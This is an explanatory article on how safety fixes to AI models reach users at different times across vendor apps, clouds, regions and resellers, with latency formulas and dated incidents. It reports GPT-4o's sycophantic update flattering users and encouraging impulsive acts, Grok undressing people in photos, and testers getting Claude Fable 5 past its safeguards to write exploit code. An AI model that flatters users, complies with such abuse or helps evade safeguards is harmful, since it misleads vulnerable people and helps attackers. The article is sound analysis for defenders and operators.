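# Version skew and safety patch delay when one AI model is sold through several clouds, regions and resellers

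## What is a safety fix, and by which routes does one model reach its users?

A large language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT reaches its users by many paths at once. The developer runs an app and an API, an interface through which other programs send requests to the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to such models to their cloud customers, from data centres in many countries. Software companies build the models into their own products, and resellers forward requests to the models. Each of these paths is a *route*, distinguished by who sells the access, who runs the servers and where the servers are.

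Sooner or later the developer finds a problem, such as a phrasing that gets the model to give dangerous instructions or a filter that misses requests it should catch. A *safety fix* is any change meant to reduce such harmful behaviour, whether to the model itself, the filters around it, the software that runs it or the rules on who may use it. The fix may reach some routes later than others, in a different form, or not at all. *Version skew* occurs when different routes serve different versions of the same model, or of its safeguards, at the same time. The term comes from distributed systems, where it describes machines that have to work together while running different releases of the same software. *Patch latency* on a given route is the time from when a fix first takes effect on any route to when it takes effect on that one.

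How long a safety fix takes to reach users depends a good deal on the kind of fix, because a deployed model has several layers and different people control them.

### The layers of a deployed model

The lowest layer is the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model answers. Only the developer can retrain them, unless it has published them for anyone to download. A fix to the weights is also the last kind to reach many business customers, because of how developers name their models. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every model ID (the name a program sends with its request) stands for one fixed version, or *snapshot*, for as long as the ID exists, and an updated version gets a new ID. A fix to the weights therefore reaches a customer only when someone there changes the model name in the code, or when the retirement of the old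 snapshot forces the change. Anthropic has also told customers that models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms. If so, two clouds that offer the same dated model offer the same weights.

An *alias*, by contrast, is a model name that the provider can point at a newer version without any action by the customer. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to chat-latest, a name that follows the model in ChatGPT, on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. A program that called this name over that period got a new model every six to nine weeks. However, OpenAI recommends other models for production use, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gave similar advice in 2025. It said that the company typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, and it advised customers with live applications to name a specific version so that behaviour stayed consistent. This is sensible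 engineering, but it means that a careful customer who tests one version and stays on it may wait longest for a repair to the weights.

Customers cannot tell from a model's name alone whether it is an alias or a snapshot. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a snapshot. Anthropic calls the belief that such undated names follow the latest version "a common misconception".

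A system prompt is text that an application's operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic writes the system prompt for its own web, desktop and mobile apps and can change it at any time, without users having to do anything. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these updates do not apply to the Claude API, where businesses write their own system prompt or use none. Adding a paragraph to Anthropic's prompt is therefore probably the easiest safety fix to make, but it is certainly among the narrowest in reach. Even within the apps, chats with web search turned on use different versions of the prompt from the one Anthropic publishes.

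A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes its classifiers as Claude models, either fine-tuned or specially prompted, that each look for particular kinds of violation during the conversation. Rerouting usually means *fallback*, in which a less capable model answers the blocked request so that the user gets something other than a refusal. Whoever operates the classifier can retrain it or change its threshold, and customers on that route get the change at once, whichever snapshot they call, though they may never learn of it. Different routes may have different filters.

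The same is largely true of the serving software, which receives requests, distributes them among machines, runs them through the weights and picks each next word from the model's output. Anthropic tells customers that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can all change while the model ID stays the same, and that such an update is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its software encoded images, which had made both models worse at understanding them. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. The bug affected quality rather than safety, but a safety fix in the same software would also immediately reach everyone whose requests pass through it. A company that runs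 the model on its own serving software would need to make the fix itself, if its software had the fault at all.

Classifiers check a request while it is under way, whereas account monitoring searches many requests, often afterwards, for patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it applies to models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, lists offline monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside the real-time classifiers. With GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI added a related monitor that checks for misaligned behaviour during agent work and can stop a conversation for review. It covers only supported requests made through the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces. Monitoring usually leads to action against an account. Anthropic, for example, can switch off Claude's ability to operate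 a computer for accounts that show signs of misuse.

To monitor accounts, a company needs access to the data they send, and customers can limit that access. Banks and hospitals often insist that the developer keep none of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a programme for such customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data for misuse detection in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic plans to support it in phases on its own services and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers opt in separately to storing the data themselves, to managing their own encryption keys and to fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. An improvement to account monitoring can therefore depend on each customer's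 storage and settings as well as on Anthropic.

Finally, access rules determine which model and safeguards each user gets. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, only to organisations that had passed one of its verification programmes, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. One of these programmes is for security professionals, whose legitimate work often looks like an attack. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access, each with looser cyber safeguards than the public gets. On most products, approval takes effect only once an administrator turns the tier on. On the service that Google operates, this involves linking the project, accepting an addendum to the contract and switching on data sharing for each model and location.

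Two accounts calling the same model by the same route can have different safeguards by design, so anyone measuring skew has to rule out access tiers before attributing a difference to a late fix. A customer who ignores a new snapshot keeps the flawed one, whereas a customer who ignores a tightened access rule loses the looser safeguards. From December 15, 2026, for example, the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived keys. In Anthropic's own console, a workspace that does not meet the requirements stays inactive in the programme.

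### The routes, with Claude as the example

The number of routes to Claude has grown recently. According to *Build AI agents that scale*, a guide for startups from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the launch of Claude Platform on AWS in May 2026 added a third option to Anthropic's API and Amazon's Bedrock service. The table groups the routes by who runs the servers, and its last column shows who has to act, and in what order, before a new version of the model takes effect.

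| Route | Example with Claude | Who runs the model servers | Who has to act, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | claude.ai, desktop and mobile apps | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Developer's own API | Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic; the customer, if the fix has a new model ID |
| Developer-operated service sold through a cloud | Claude Platform on AWS; Claude in Microsoft Foundry; Claude Models on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic; the cloud company handles login and billing | Anthropic; the customer, if the fix has a new model ID |
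| Cloud-operated service | Amazon Bedrock; Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Amazon or Google | Anthropic; the cloud company; the customer, if the fix has a new model ID |
| Product that embeds a model | Replit's AI integrations | Whoever runs the route that the product's maker buys from | Everyone on that route, with the product's maker as the customer |
| Third-party host | None, since Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights; common for models with published weights | The host | The developer; the host; often the customer |
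| Relay | A reseller that forwards requests to Claude | Whoever runs the service behind the relay | Everyone on that route; sometimes the relay |
| Downloaded weights | None, for the same reason | The user | The developer; the user |

Amazon's cloud sells Claude through two services, which make the clearest comparison because the seller is the same and only the operator differs. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, with Amazon handling login and billing, while Amazon operates Bedrock. According to a table in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, new features typically appear on that platform the same day as on Anthropic's own API, while features on Bedrock follow Bedrock's release schedule. AWS likewise says that availability on Bedrock depends on Bedrock's "integration timeline". Anthropic explains that most new features need no separate integration step on Claude Platform on AWS because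 it runs both that platform and its own API.

These statements cover features and new model launches, and neither company mentions safety fixes in them. It seems reasonable to expect a fix to follow the same path, since a new filter or a patched router has to get into the serving software just as a feature does. But a company can treat an urgent repair differently from a new feature, and the release schedule for features doesn't give a number of days for either. The comparison does show that there is an extra company in the chain. Some customers have good reason to accept that. Anthropic sends organisations to Bedrock if they need certain US government security authorisations or must have Amazon as the only company that processes their data, so some of the most heavily regulated users of Claude get it through the route with the extra step.

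Google Cloud likewise tells customers that they can use Claude on its platform in two ways. In the first, Anthropic runs the service, and Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* promises all models and capabilities "at launch". In the second, Google runs the service and decides when each model retires, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Their official names differ only in the words in brackets at the end, and Anthropic has published guidance to help customers tell which one they are using. A customer who needs that guidance will also have trouble working out whose fix announcements to follow.

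On Microsoft's cloud, knowing who operates Claude is not quite enough to tell what a customer is running. Microsoft offers two hosting options, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Anthropic operates both, one on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure and the other on its own. The Azure option has only some of the models, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes equal features and models as an aim "over time". When a model is available in both options, Azure is the default. Customers can also give a deployment any name, which their programs then use in place of the model ID, so someone reading the code later may not see which version is running.

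Anthropic's *Model deprecations* makes the same distinction between operators. The Claude API and the developer-operated services share one set of dates for withdrawing models, while Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own. The page also defines a "legacy" status for models that will no longer receive updates. The weights behind a model ID never change, so these updates are presumably to the layers around them, but Anthropic does not specify which layers.

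A single route can also vary by location. A cloud customer usually chooses between a global endpoint and a regional one. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes the global endpoint as sending each request to whichever region has capacity. The regional endpoint keeps requests within a chosen geography. If an operator upgrades its regions one after another, a customer on the global endpoint could reach both the old and new software within the same hour, while a customer who must keep data in one region waits until that region is upgraded.

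Users farther from the developer know less about what they are running. Replit, which sells a tool for building software, offers models from several developers in it. In a forum post, *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a customer who had read that OpenAI was about to withdraw GPT-4o asked whether Replit called a pinned snapshot or the alias, because the answer determined whether the customer's own project would keep working. This is only one anecdote, but in general the maker of a product picks the model version, and the product's users can't change it and often can't find out what it is.

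A relay adds a company that runs no model. APIYI's *chat-latest* shows that customers notice little difference, because an existing program needs only a new request address and a key from the reseller, and everything else matches OpenAI's own API. A fix in the layers behind the relay also reaches the relay's customers if the relay forwards each request to the model it names, but whether it does so needs separate evidence.

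When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of each copy once someone downloads it. The developer can release a repaired version, but each host or user running the old copy decides whether to replace it. The weights also don't include the developer's classifiers and account monitoring, which apply only if the developer publishes them too and the host chooses to run them.

### Three delays, and how to measure them

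People who complain that a fix came late may mean any of three delays.

The earliest delay runs from the discovery of a flaw to a finished fix. It depends almost entirely on the developer and is the same for every route. Sometimes it doesn't affect users, because testers find the flaw before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes such a case. Two government bodies that test AI systems, one American and one British, probed several successive versions of the company's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and Anthropic used their findings to strengthen the classifiers.

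The next delay runs from when the fix is finished to when it takes effect on a route. Part of this is the wait until the fix works anywhere, which outsiders can rarely see. The rest is patch latency, which differs from route to route. The last delay runs from when a fixed version becomes available on a route to when customers use it. This delay is practically zero for a new classifier or patched serving software, but for a new snapshot it lasts as long as the customer takes to test it and switch.

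Patch latency has a simple definition in symbols. Let t_0 be the time at which the fix first takes effect on any route, and t_r the time at which it takes effect on route r. For a fix that requires customers to switch, t_r is the time at which the fixed version becomes available there. The latency of route r is then

L_r = t_r − t_0

and the skew, measured in time, is the gap between the slowest route and the fastest:

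S = max(L_r) − min(L_r)

If the comparison includes the first route to get the fix, the smallest latency is zero and the skew equals the latency of the slowest route. A comparison of, say, two clouds that both got the fix late can show a small skew even though both latencies are long. To see how much use of the model a delay affects, let w_r be the share of all traffic that passes through route r, with the shares adding up to one. The average exposure is

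E = Σ (w_r × L_r)

Suppose, for example, that 70% of a model's traffic gets the fix at once, 25% gets it after 12 days and the remaining 5% after 90 days. The skew is 90 days. The average exposure is 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.05 × 90 = 0 + 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 days. The smallest route accounts for 4.5 of those days, or 60%. The companies could reduce the average by 1.5 days either by halving the delay on the middle route to 6 days or by cutting the delay on the smallest route to 60 days.

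If a route never gets the fix, its latency is infinite, and so is the average. In practice, latency can be counted up to a fixed date instead. If the smallest route in the example still lacked the fix after a year, it would add 0.05 × 365, or 18.25 days, to the average, which would then be 21.25 days and still rising.

The formula also leaves out the customers' own delay, which can be the larger part of the total. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the fix came as a new snapshot and that half the traffic on the fastest route, or 35% of all traffic, stayed on the old one for 60 days. That would add 0.35 × 60, or 21 days, to the average of 7.5, even though that route's patch latency is zero.

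Weighting each route's delay by its share of traffic is reasonable for flaws that harm people by accident, such as bad medical advice, because those people are spread across the routes roughly as the traffic is. It works poorly for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a dangerous answer can look for the route that still gives it. If access to the slowest route is easy to buy, it hardly matters that the route carries only 5% of the traffic, so the relevant measure for misuse is the 90 days that route takes to get the fix.

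## How long have fixes taken to reach each route?

Developers seldom publish the date a fix took effect on each route, so the evidence comes from a few incidents in which they or outside testers gave enough dates to compare. The best-documented incident involved faults that made Claude's answers worse but not dangerous. It still gives some idea of how quickly a safety fix would arrive, because the repairs had to reach the same servers.

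### Three serving faults in Claude, August and September 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic offered Claude through its own services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The model ran on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Users began complaining of poor answers in early August, and by the end of the month the complaints were frequent enough for Anthropic to investigate. It found three separate faults, which Anthropic's Sam McAllister described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

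The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set aside a pool of servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. From August 5, some short requests went to that pool and came back with worse answers. Anthropic did not explain why those servers handled short requests badly. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how the system spread its load sent many more short requests to the pool, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have the follow-up messages sent there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

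The clouds had the same fault, but it started later there and touched far fewer requests. The dates and shares below are from Anthropic.

| Route | Fault began | Share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Fix complete by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | August 5 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | September 16 |
| Amazon Bedrock | August 12 | 0.18% at the peak | September 18 |
| Vertex AI | August 27 | Below 0.0004% | September 16 |

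Anthropic first deployed the fix on September 4. The September 16 completion date covers both its own services and Vertex AI, so Bedrock finished only two days after them. However, *Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice on Anthropic's status page, gives September 4 as the end of the fault on Anthropic's own services. The two dates are compatible if the first deployment fixed nearly all the misrouting and the remaining servers took another 12 days. In that case, the patch latency was close to zero for Anthropic's own services, up to 12 days for Vertex AI and up to 14 days for Bedrock. The skew between the fastest and slowest route was therefore about two days if latency is measured until the last server has the fix, or up to about two weeks if it is measured until the fix starts working on a route. Anthropic did not publish the dates on which the fix first took effect on the two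 clouds, which are needed to calculate the second figure exactly.

Anthropic also did not explain why Bedrock finished last or how it and Amazon divided the work. The final date is a little uncertain. Anthropic dated the postmortem September 17 but wrote in it that the Bedrock rollout was complete by September 18, so it either gave a planned date or edited the text afterwards.

Anthropic's status page would have misled a Bedrock customer who was following it. On September 9 Anthropic announced there that it had rolled out a fix for the routing fault, and on the evening of September 17 it marked the whole incident as resolved. The notice listed only Anthropic's own apps, console, API and Claude Code. It was accurate, or nearly so, for those services, but it gave no date for completing the fix on Bedrock.

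The second fault corrupted Claude's output on Anthropic's own API but not on either cloud. On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured the API's TPU servers. A setting meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared, so an answer to an English question might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The errors continued until August 28 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and until September 2 for Sonnet 4, when Anthropic reversed the change.

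The third was a compiler fault that came out of an attempted repair. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random from the most likely. On TPUs the calculation is spread over many chips, whose rankings have to match. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which turns Anthropic's code into chip instructions, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most likely sometimes didn't, and that token was dropped altogether. Anthropic had put in a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to address the cause and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

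The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. The software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly, and for some batch sizes and model configurations this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the outcome could change when an engineer switched on a debugging tool. Anthropic reversed the rewrite for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Claude Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing that user complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the rewrite there too. It then moved to an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency. The clouds were again unaffected. But two models on Anthropic's own service got the same repair eight days apart, so the route alone doesn't determine how long a fix takes.

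Finding the routing fault took longer than delivering the fix to every route. The first fix was deployed 30 days after the fault was introduced, and the last route had it at most 14 days later. Anthropic's tests had missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. Anthropic presumably sees even less on Bedrock, where Amazon processes the data.

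The variety of hardware made diagnosis harder too. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports pointed to no single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), wondered whether the flexibility of using three kinds of chip was worth the harm to development speed and customers. Another commenter there, Mike Hearn, was more struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. A safety flaw that appeared on only one type of chip would presumably be just as hard to find, and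 harder if only rare, dangerous requests triggered it.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 was closer to a safety fix. The update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this sycophancy raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

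OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. On April 29 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback had finished overnight for free users and that paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

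OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which it could do within hours, and then changed the weights, which took a day. Both fixes were quick because OpenAI controlled the whole route and still had the earlier model to go back to. Recognising the problem took longer, as it had with Claude. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

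It is not clear whether the update was ever released outside ChatGPT. If it was, the most likely route was chatgpt-4o-latest, an API alias. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that the previous GPT-4o update, on March 27, was released in ChatGPT and through this alias at the same time, with a dated model to follow "in the coming weeks". If OpenAI did the same in April, developers who called the alias got the flattering model but probably not Sunday night's fix, which was made to ChatGPT's own system prompt. However, the entries for April 25 and April 29 mention no API model. OpenAI's first notice about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the longer account that followed also discuss only ChatGPT.

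Customers on dated snapshots were almost certainly safe, because the update lasted less than a week and could not have become a dated model in that time if that step took weeks. Customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud should also have been safe if Azure offered GPT-4o only as fixed versions. OpenAI's accounts of the update don't mention Azure, so Azure customers had to work this out for themselves.

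In a smaller case six weeks later, on June 6, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The one-sentence announcement doesn't specify which routes had the snapshot.

### Grok's image restrictions, January 2026

In the Grok case, people deliberately misused the product to cause harm, and the company was adding protections to a product already in use rather than withdrawing a bad update. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, including women and children, or put them in bikinis. People could reach Grok's image tools on X by replying to the Grok account or pressing an edit button, or they could use the separate Grok app and website.

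The first restriction limited who could use Grok's image tools. By Friday, January 9, Grok was telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, but the standalone app still made pictures for anyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). TechSpot reported that the rule on X stopped free users only when they replied publicly to Grok. They could still edit images on the desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in the X app.

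On January 14, X announced stronger restrictions. In a statement quoted by DW, it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, for both free and paying users. It also said it would block all users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The United Kingdom was one of those places.

Journalists and researchers tried the tools the next day. The Associated Press found that free users could still reach the editing tool through X's "Edit image" button and on the standalone website, though this did not necessarily show that the tool would still undress someone, as PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reported. Staff at The Verge could still produce "nudification" edits, according to Matthews (2026) in the Washington Times. Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics told Wired that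 he could still upload a photograph to the standalone Grok Imagine tool and have it put the person in a bikini. "We can generate nudity in ways that Grok on X cannot," he said. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* also reported that the standalone app was still generating explicit images after the announcement.

These tests give minimum delays. The subscription rule applied to public replies by January 9 but was still missing from the edit button and the standalone website on January 15, so it was delayed on those two routes by at least six days. For the stronger block, the standalone site was at least one day behind and could have been much further behind. X's announcement covered the Grok account and Grok within X, and Matthews noted that it did not mention the standalone site. The announcement also did not cover xAI's API, which other companies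 use to build on Grok, and there is no date for that route.

The differences between countries were intentional. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an overview from DeepLearning.AI, explains that X applied the editing block worldwide but the generation block only where the law required it. X had no plan to deliver the generation block in other countries, so its absence there was not a delay.

Musk's companies controlled the account, the button, the app and the website, with no independent cloud company or reseller between them and these users. The restrictions still arrived separately, so anyone blocked on X could get around them by opening another website. An extra company in the chain may lengthen a delay, but a developer can also create one by fixing the product that is attracting the most criticism and leaving the others unfixed.

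### Other dated cases

Anthropic had another run of quality problems in the spring of 2026, this time only in its own products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes that affected Claude Code, its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Users complained that it had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. On March 26, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, it added an instruction to the system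 prompt to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Customers who called the same models directly through the API avoided all three, but they would also have missed a safety improvement made in the same place. The April 10 and April 20 repairs came in numbered releases of Claude Code, which runs on the user's own machine, so users on older releases may have had to update to get them.

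Fixes can also arrive at different times within one cloud. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* lists a medium-severity vulnerability, CVE-2025-11915, in Google's service for hosting AI models. On September 28, 2025, Google fixed it at 2:43 a.m. Pacific time for one group of models, at 11:00 a.m. for models from Mistral and AI21, and at 7:10 p.m. for models that customers had deployed themselves and called over public endpoints. The last fix came more than 16 hours after the first. Customers who used dedicated or private endpoints never had the vulnerability. The flaw was in conventional software rather than a model's behaviour, but this is the only case here in which a company published the time of the fix to the minute for each group of customers. Evidently, a cloud company can record and publish such times when it treats a flaw as a security matter.

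Some faults come from software that neither the developer nor the cloud runs. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes a fault in two versions of LiteLLM's gateway, a program that companies place between their applications and the models they buy. The fault affected Claude Code sessions sent through Bedrock between July 4 and July 10, 2026. It stopped Claude from reusing text it had already processed, which doubled or tripled some teams' daily costs but didn't affect the answers. LiteLLM fixed the fault in its next version, but each company running the gateway had to install that version itself. A gateway fault that dropped a safety setting would need the same kind of repair, which neither Anthropic nor Amazon could deliver.

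### When a slow route is the safer one

Most of these incidents began with a change that made things worse. Customers on other routes often avoided the problem because the change had not reached them, so a slower route is not necessarily more dangerous.

The effect can be put in the terms already used for patch latency. Let D be the time that a bad update stays in effect on the first route before the developer repairs or withdraws it, a_r the extra time before the update arrives on route r, and L_r the patch latency of that route. The time for which users of route r are exposed is then

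X_r = D + L_r − a_r

In the Claude routing fault, D was 30 days, from August 5 to September 4. Bedrock got the fault 7 days late and the complete fix up to 14 days late, so it had the fault for at most 30 + 14 − 7 = 37 days. Vertex AI got the fault 22 days late and the complete fix up to 12 days late, so it had the fault for at most 30 + 12 − 22 = 20 days. Vertex AI's customers had the fault for less time than customers of Anthropic's own services, and Bedrock's had it for longer if the fault on Anthropic's services really ended on September 4. It affected so few requests on both clouds that the total harm was much smaller than on Anthropic's services.

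If a route is equally late with bad updates and with repairs, L_r and a_r cancel out, and its users are exposed for as long as everyone else, but later. If the delay is longer than D, the developer discovers the mistake before the update reaches them and can withdraw it, so the formula no longer applies and the exposure is zero.

The table applies a 14-day delay, the upper figure for Bedrock, to the faulty changes described above and to one more from OpenAI's release notes. In the added case, OpenAI unintentionally shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at the "Extended" setting in ChatGPT in January 2026 and restored it on February 4. The last column assumes that the developer would have cancelled each update on the slow route as soon as it reversed that update on the fast one.

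| Faulty change | In effect | Days | Would a 14-day delay have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests to wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | 30 | No |
| Claude: corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | 8 | Yes |
| Claude: compiler fault | August 25 or 26 to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) or 12 (Opus 3), 2025 | 9–18 | For Haiku 3.5 only |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | April 24 to 28–29, 2025 | 4–5 | Yes |
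| o4-mini: more content flags | Ended June 6, 2025 | Under 7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2: shortened thinking | January 10 to February 4, 2026 | 25 | No |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | 34 | No |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | 15 | No |
| Claude Code: short answers | April 16 to 20, 2026 | 4 | Yes |

A two-week delay would have been long enough to avoid about half of these mistakes. These are only the mistakes that developers noticed and chose to describe, and a fault that nobody notices for a year gets through any practical delay. The obvious, widespread faults tended to be short-lived, so a delay protects most against mistakes that users would quickly spot anyway.

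Separation, as well as delay, kept some faults from reaching the other routes. Anthropic put the bad configuration of August 25 on the servers behind its own API, and its account gives no indication that the same configuration was going to Bedrock or Vertex AI. The 2026 changes to Claude Code were to a product that API customers don't use. The drawback of separation is that a route with its own configuration also needs its own repair, which someone has to remember to make.

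Delay has no such benefit when every route has had the flaw from the start. In that case a_r is zero, and each day of latency adds a day of exposure. Grok's compliance with requests to undress people was one such flaw. A less dramatic one was GPT-5 Instant's weakness in recognising signs of mental and emotional distress, which OpenAI updated the model to address on October 3, 2025. The update began reaching ChatGPT users that day, according to the release notes, which give no date for the API. But in February and May 2026, OpenAI announced updates to its Instant models for ChatGPT and the API together. If the October update reached the API late or not at all, distressed people using apps built on the API went without the improvement, for much the same reason that customers on dated snapshots did not get the flattering GPT-4o.

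As a rough comparison, suppose a route gets every change 14 days late. The delay spares its users 5 days of exposure to each bad update that the developer withdraws after 5 days, as happened with GPT-4o, but adds 14 days of exposure to each existing flaw that an update fixes. If the flaws are equally serious, the route has to avoid about three bad updates for every late fix before the delay reduces its users' total exposure. It has to avoid even more when the fix blocks a dangerous kind of misuse, because a model that helps someone build a weapon does more damage in a day than a flattering chatbot.

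Operators can, to some extent, hold back ordinary updates while rushing safety fixes through. Staged rollout, in which a change goes to a small share of users first, rests on similar reasoning. But a safety fix is also a change and can itself be faulty. The rewrite that triggered Claude's compiler fault was meant as a repair, and Anthropic's normal practice of trying changes on small groups of users first did not catch the problem. Turning a filter back on or restoring a model that has already run for months is less risky than installing new code or weights, so sending that sort of fix everywhere at once is easier to justify.

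## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn and repaired?

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest model, Claude Fable 5, through every sales channel at once. The model returned 19 days later with a new safety classifier. More dates are public for this fix than for any other safety fix to a model sold through several clouds, although none are public for Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

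### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), customers could use it that day through Anthropic's own API, both of Amazon's services, and Google's and Microsoft's clouds. GitHub began adding it to Copilot, its programming assistant. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

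Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order. Effective immediately, it barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

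Anthropic announced the withdrawal on its status page at 8:50 p.m. Eastern time, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS posted a notice 36 minutes later, at 9:26 p.m., saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout Copilot the same day.

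The two status notices were 36 minutes apart. They show when the companies told customers, but requests may have started failing a little earlier or later. Bedrock seems to have stopped serving the model within about an hour of Anthropic's own services, whereas the complete repair of the 2025 routing fault took up to two weeks to reach Bedrock. The difference makes sense because an operator can withdraw a model by refusing requests for it, without installing or testing anything new. Amazon still had to act, since Anthropic does not run the Bedrock servers.

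The government has publicly given only general reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter cited national security without explaining the specific concern, and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the administration feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

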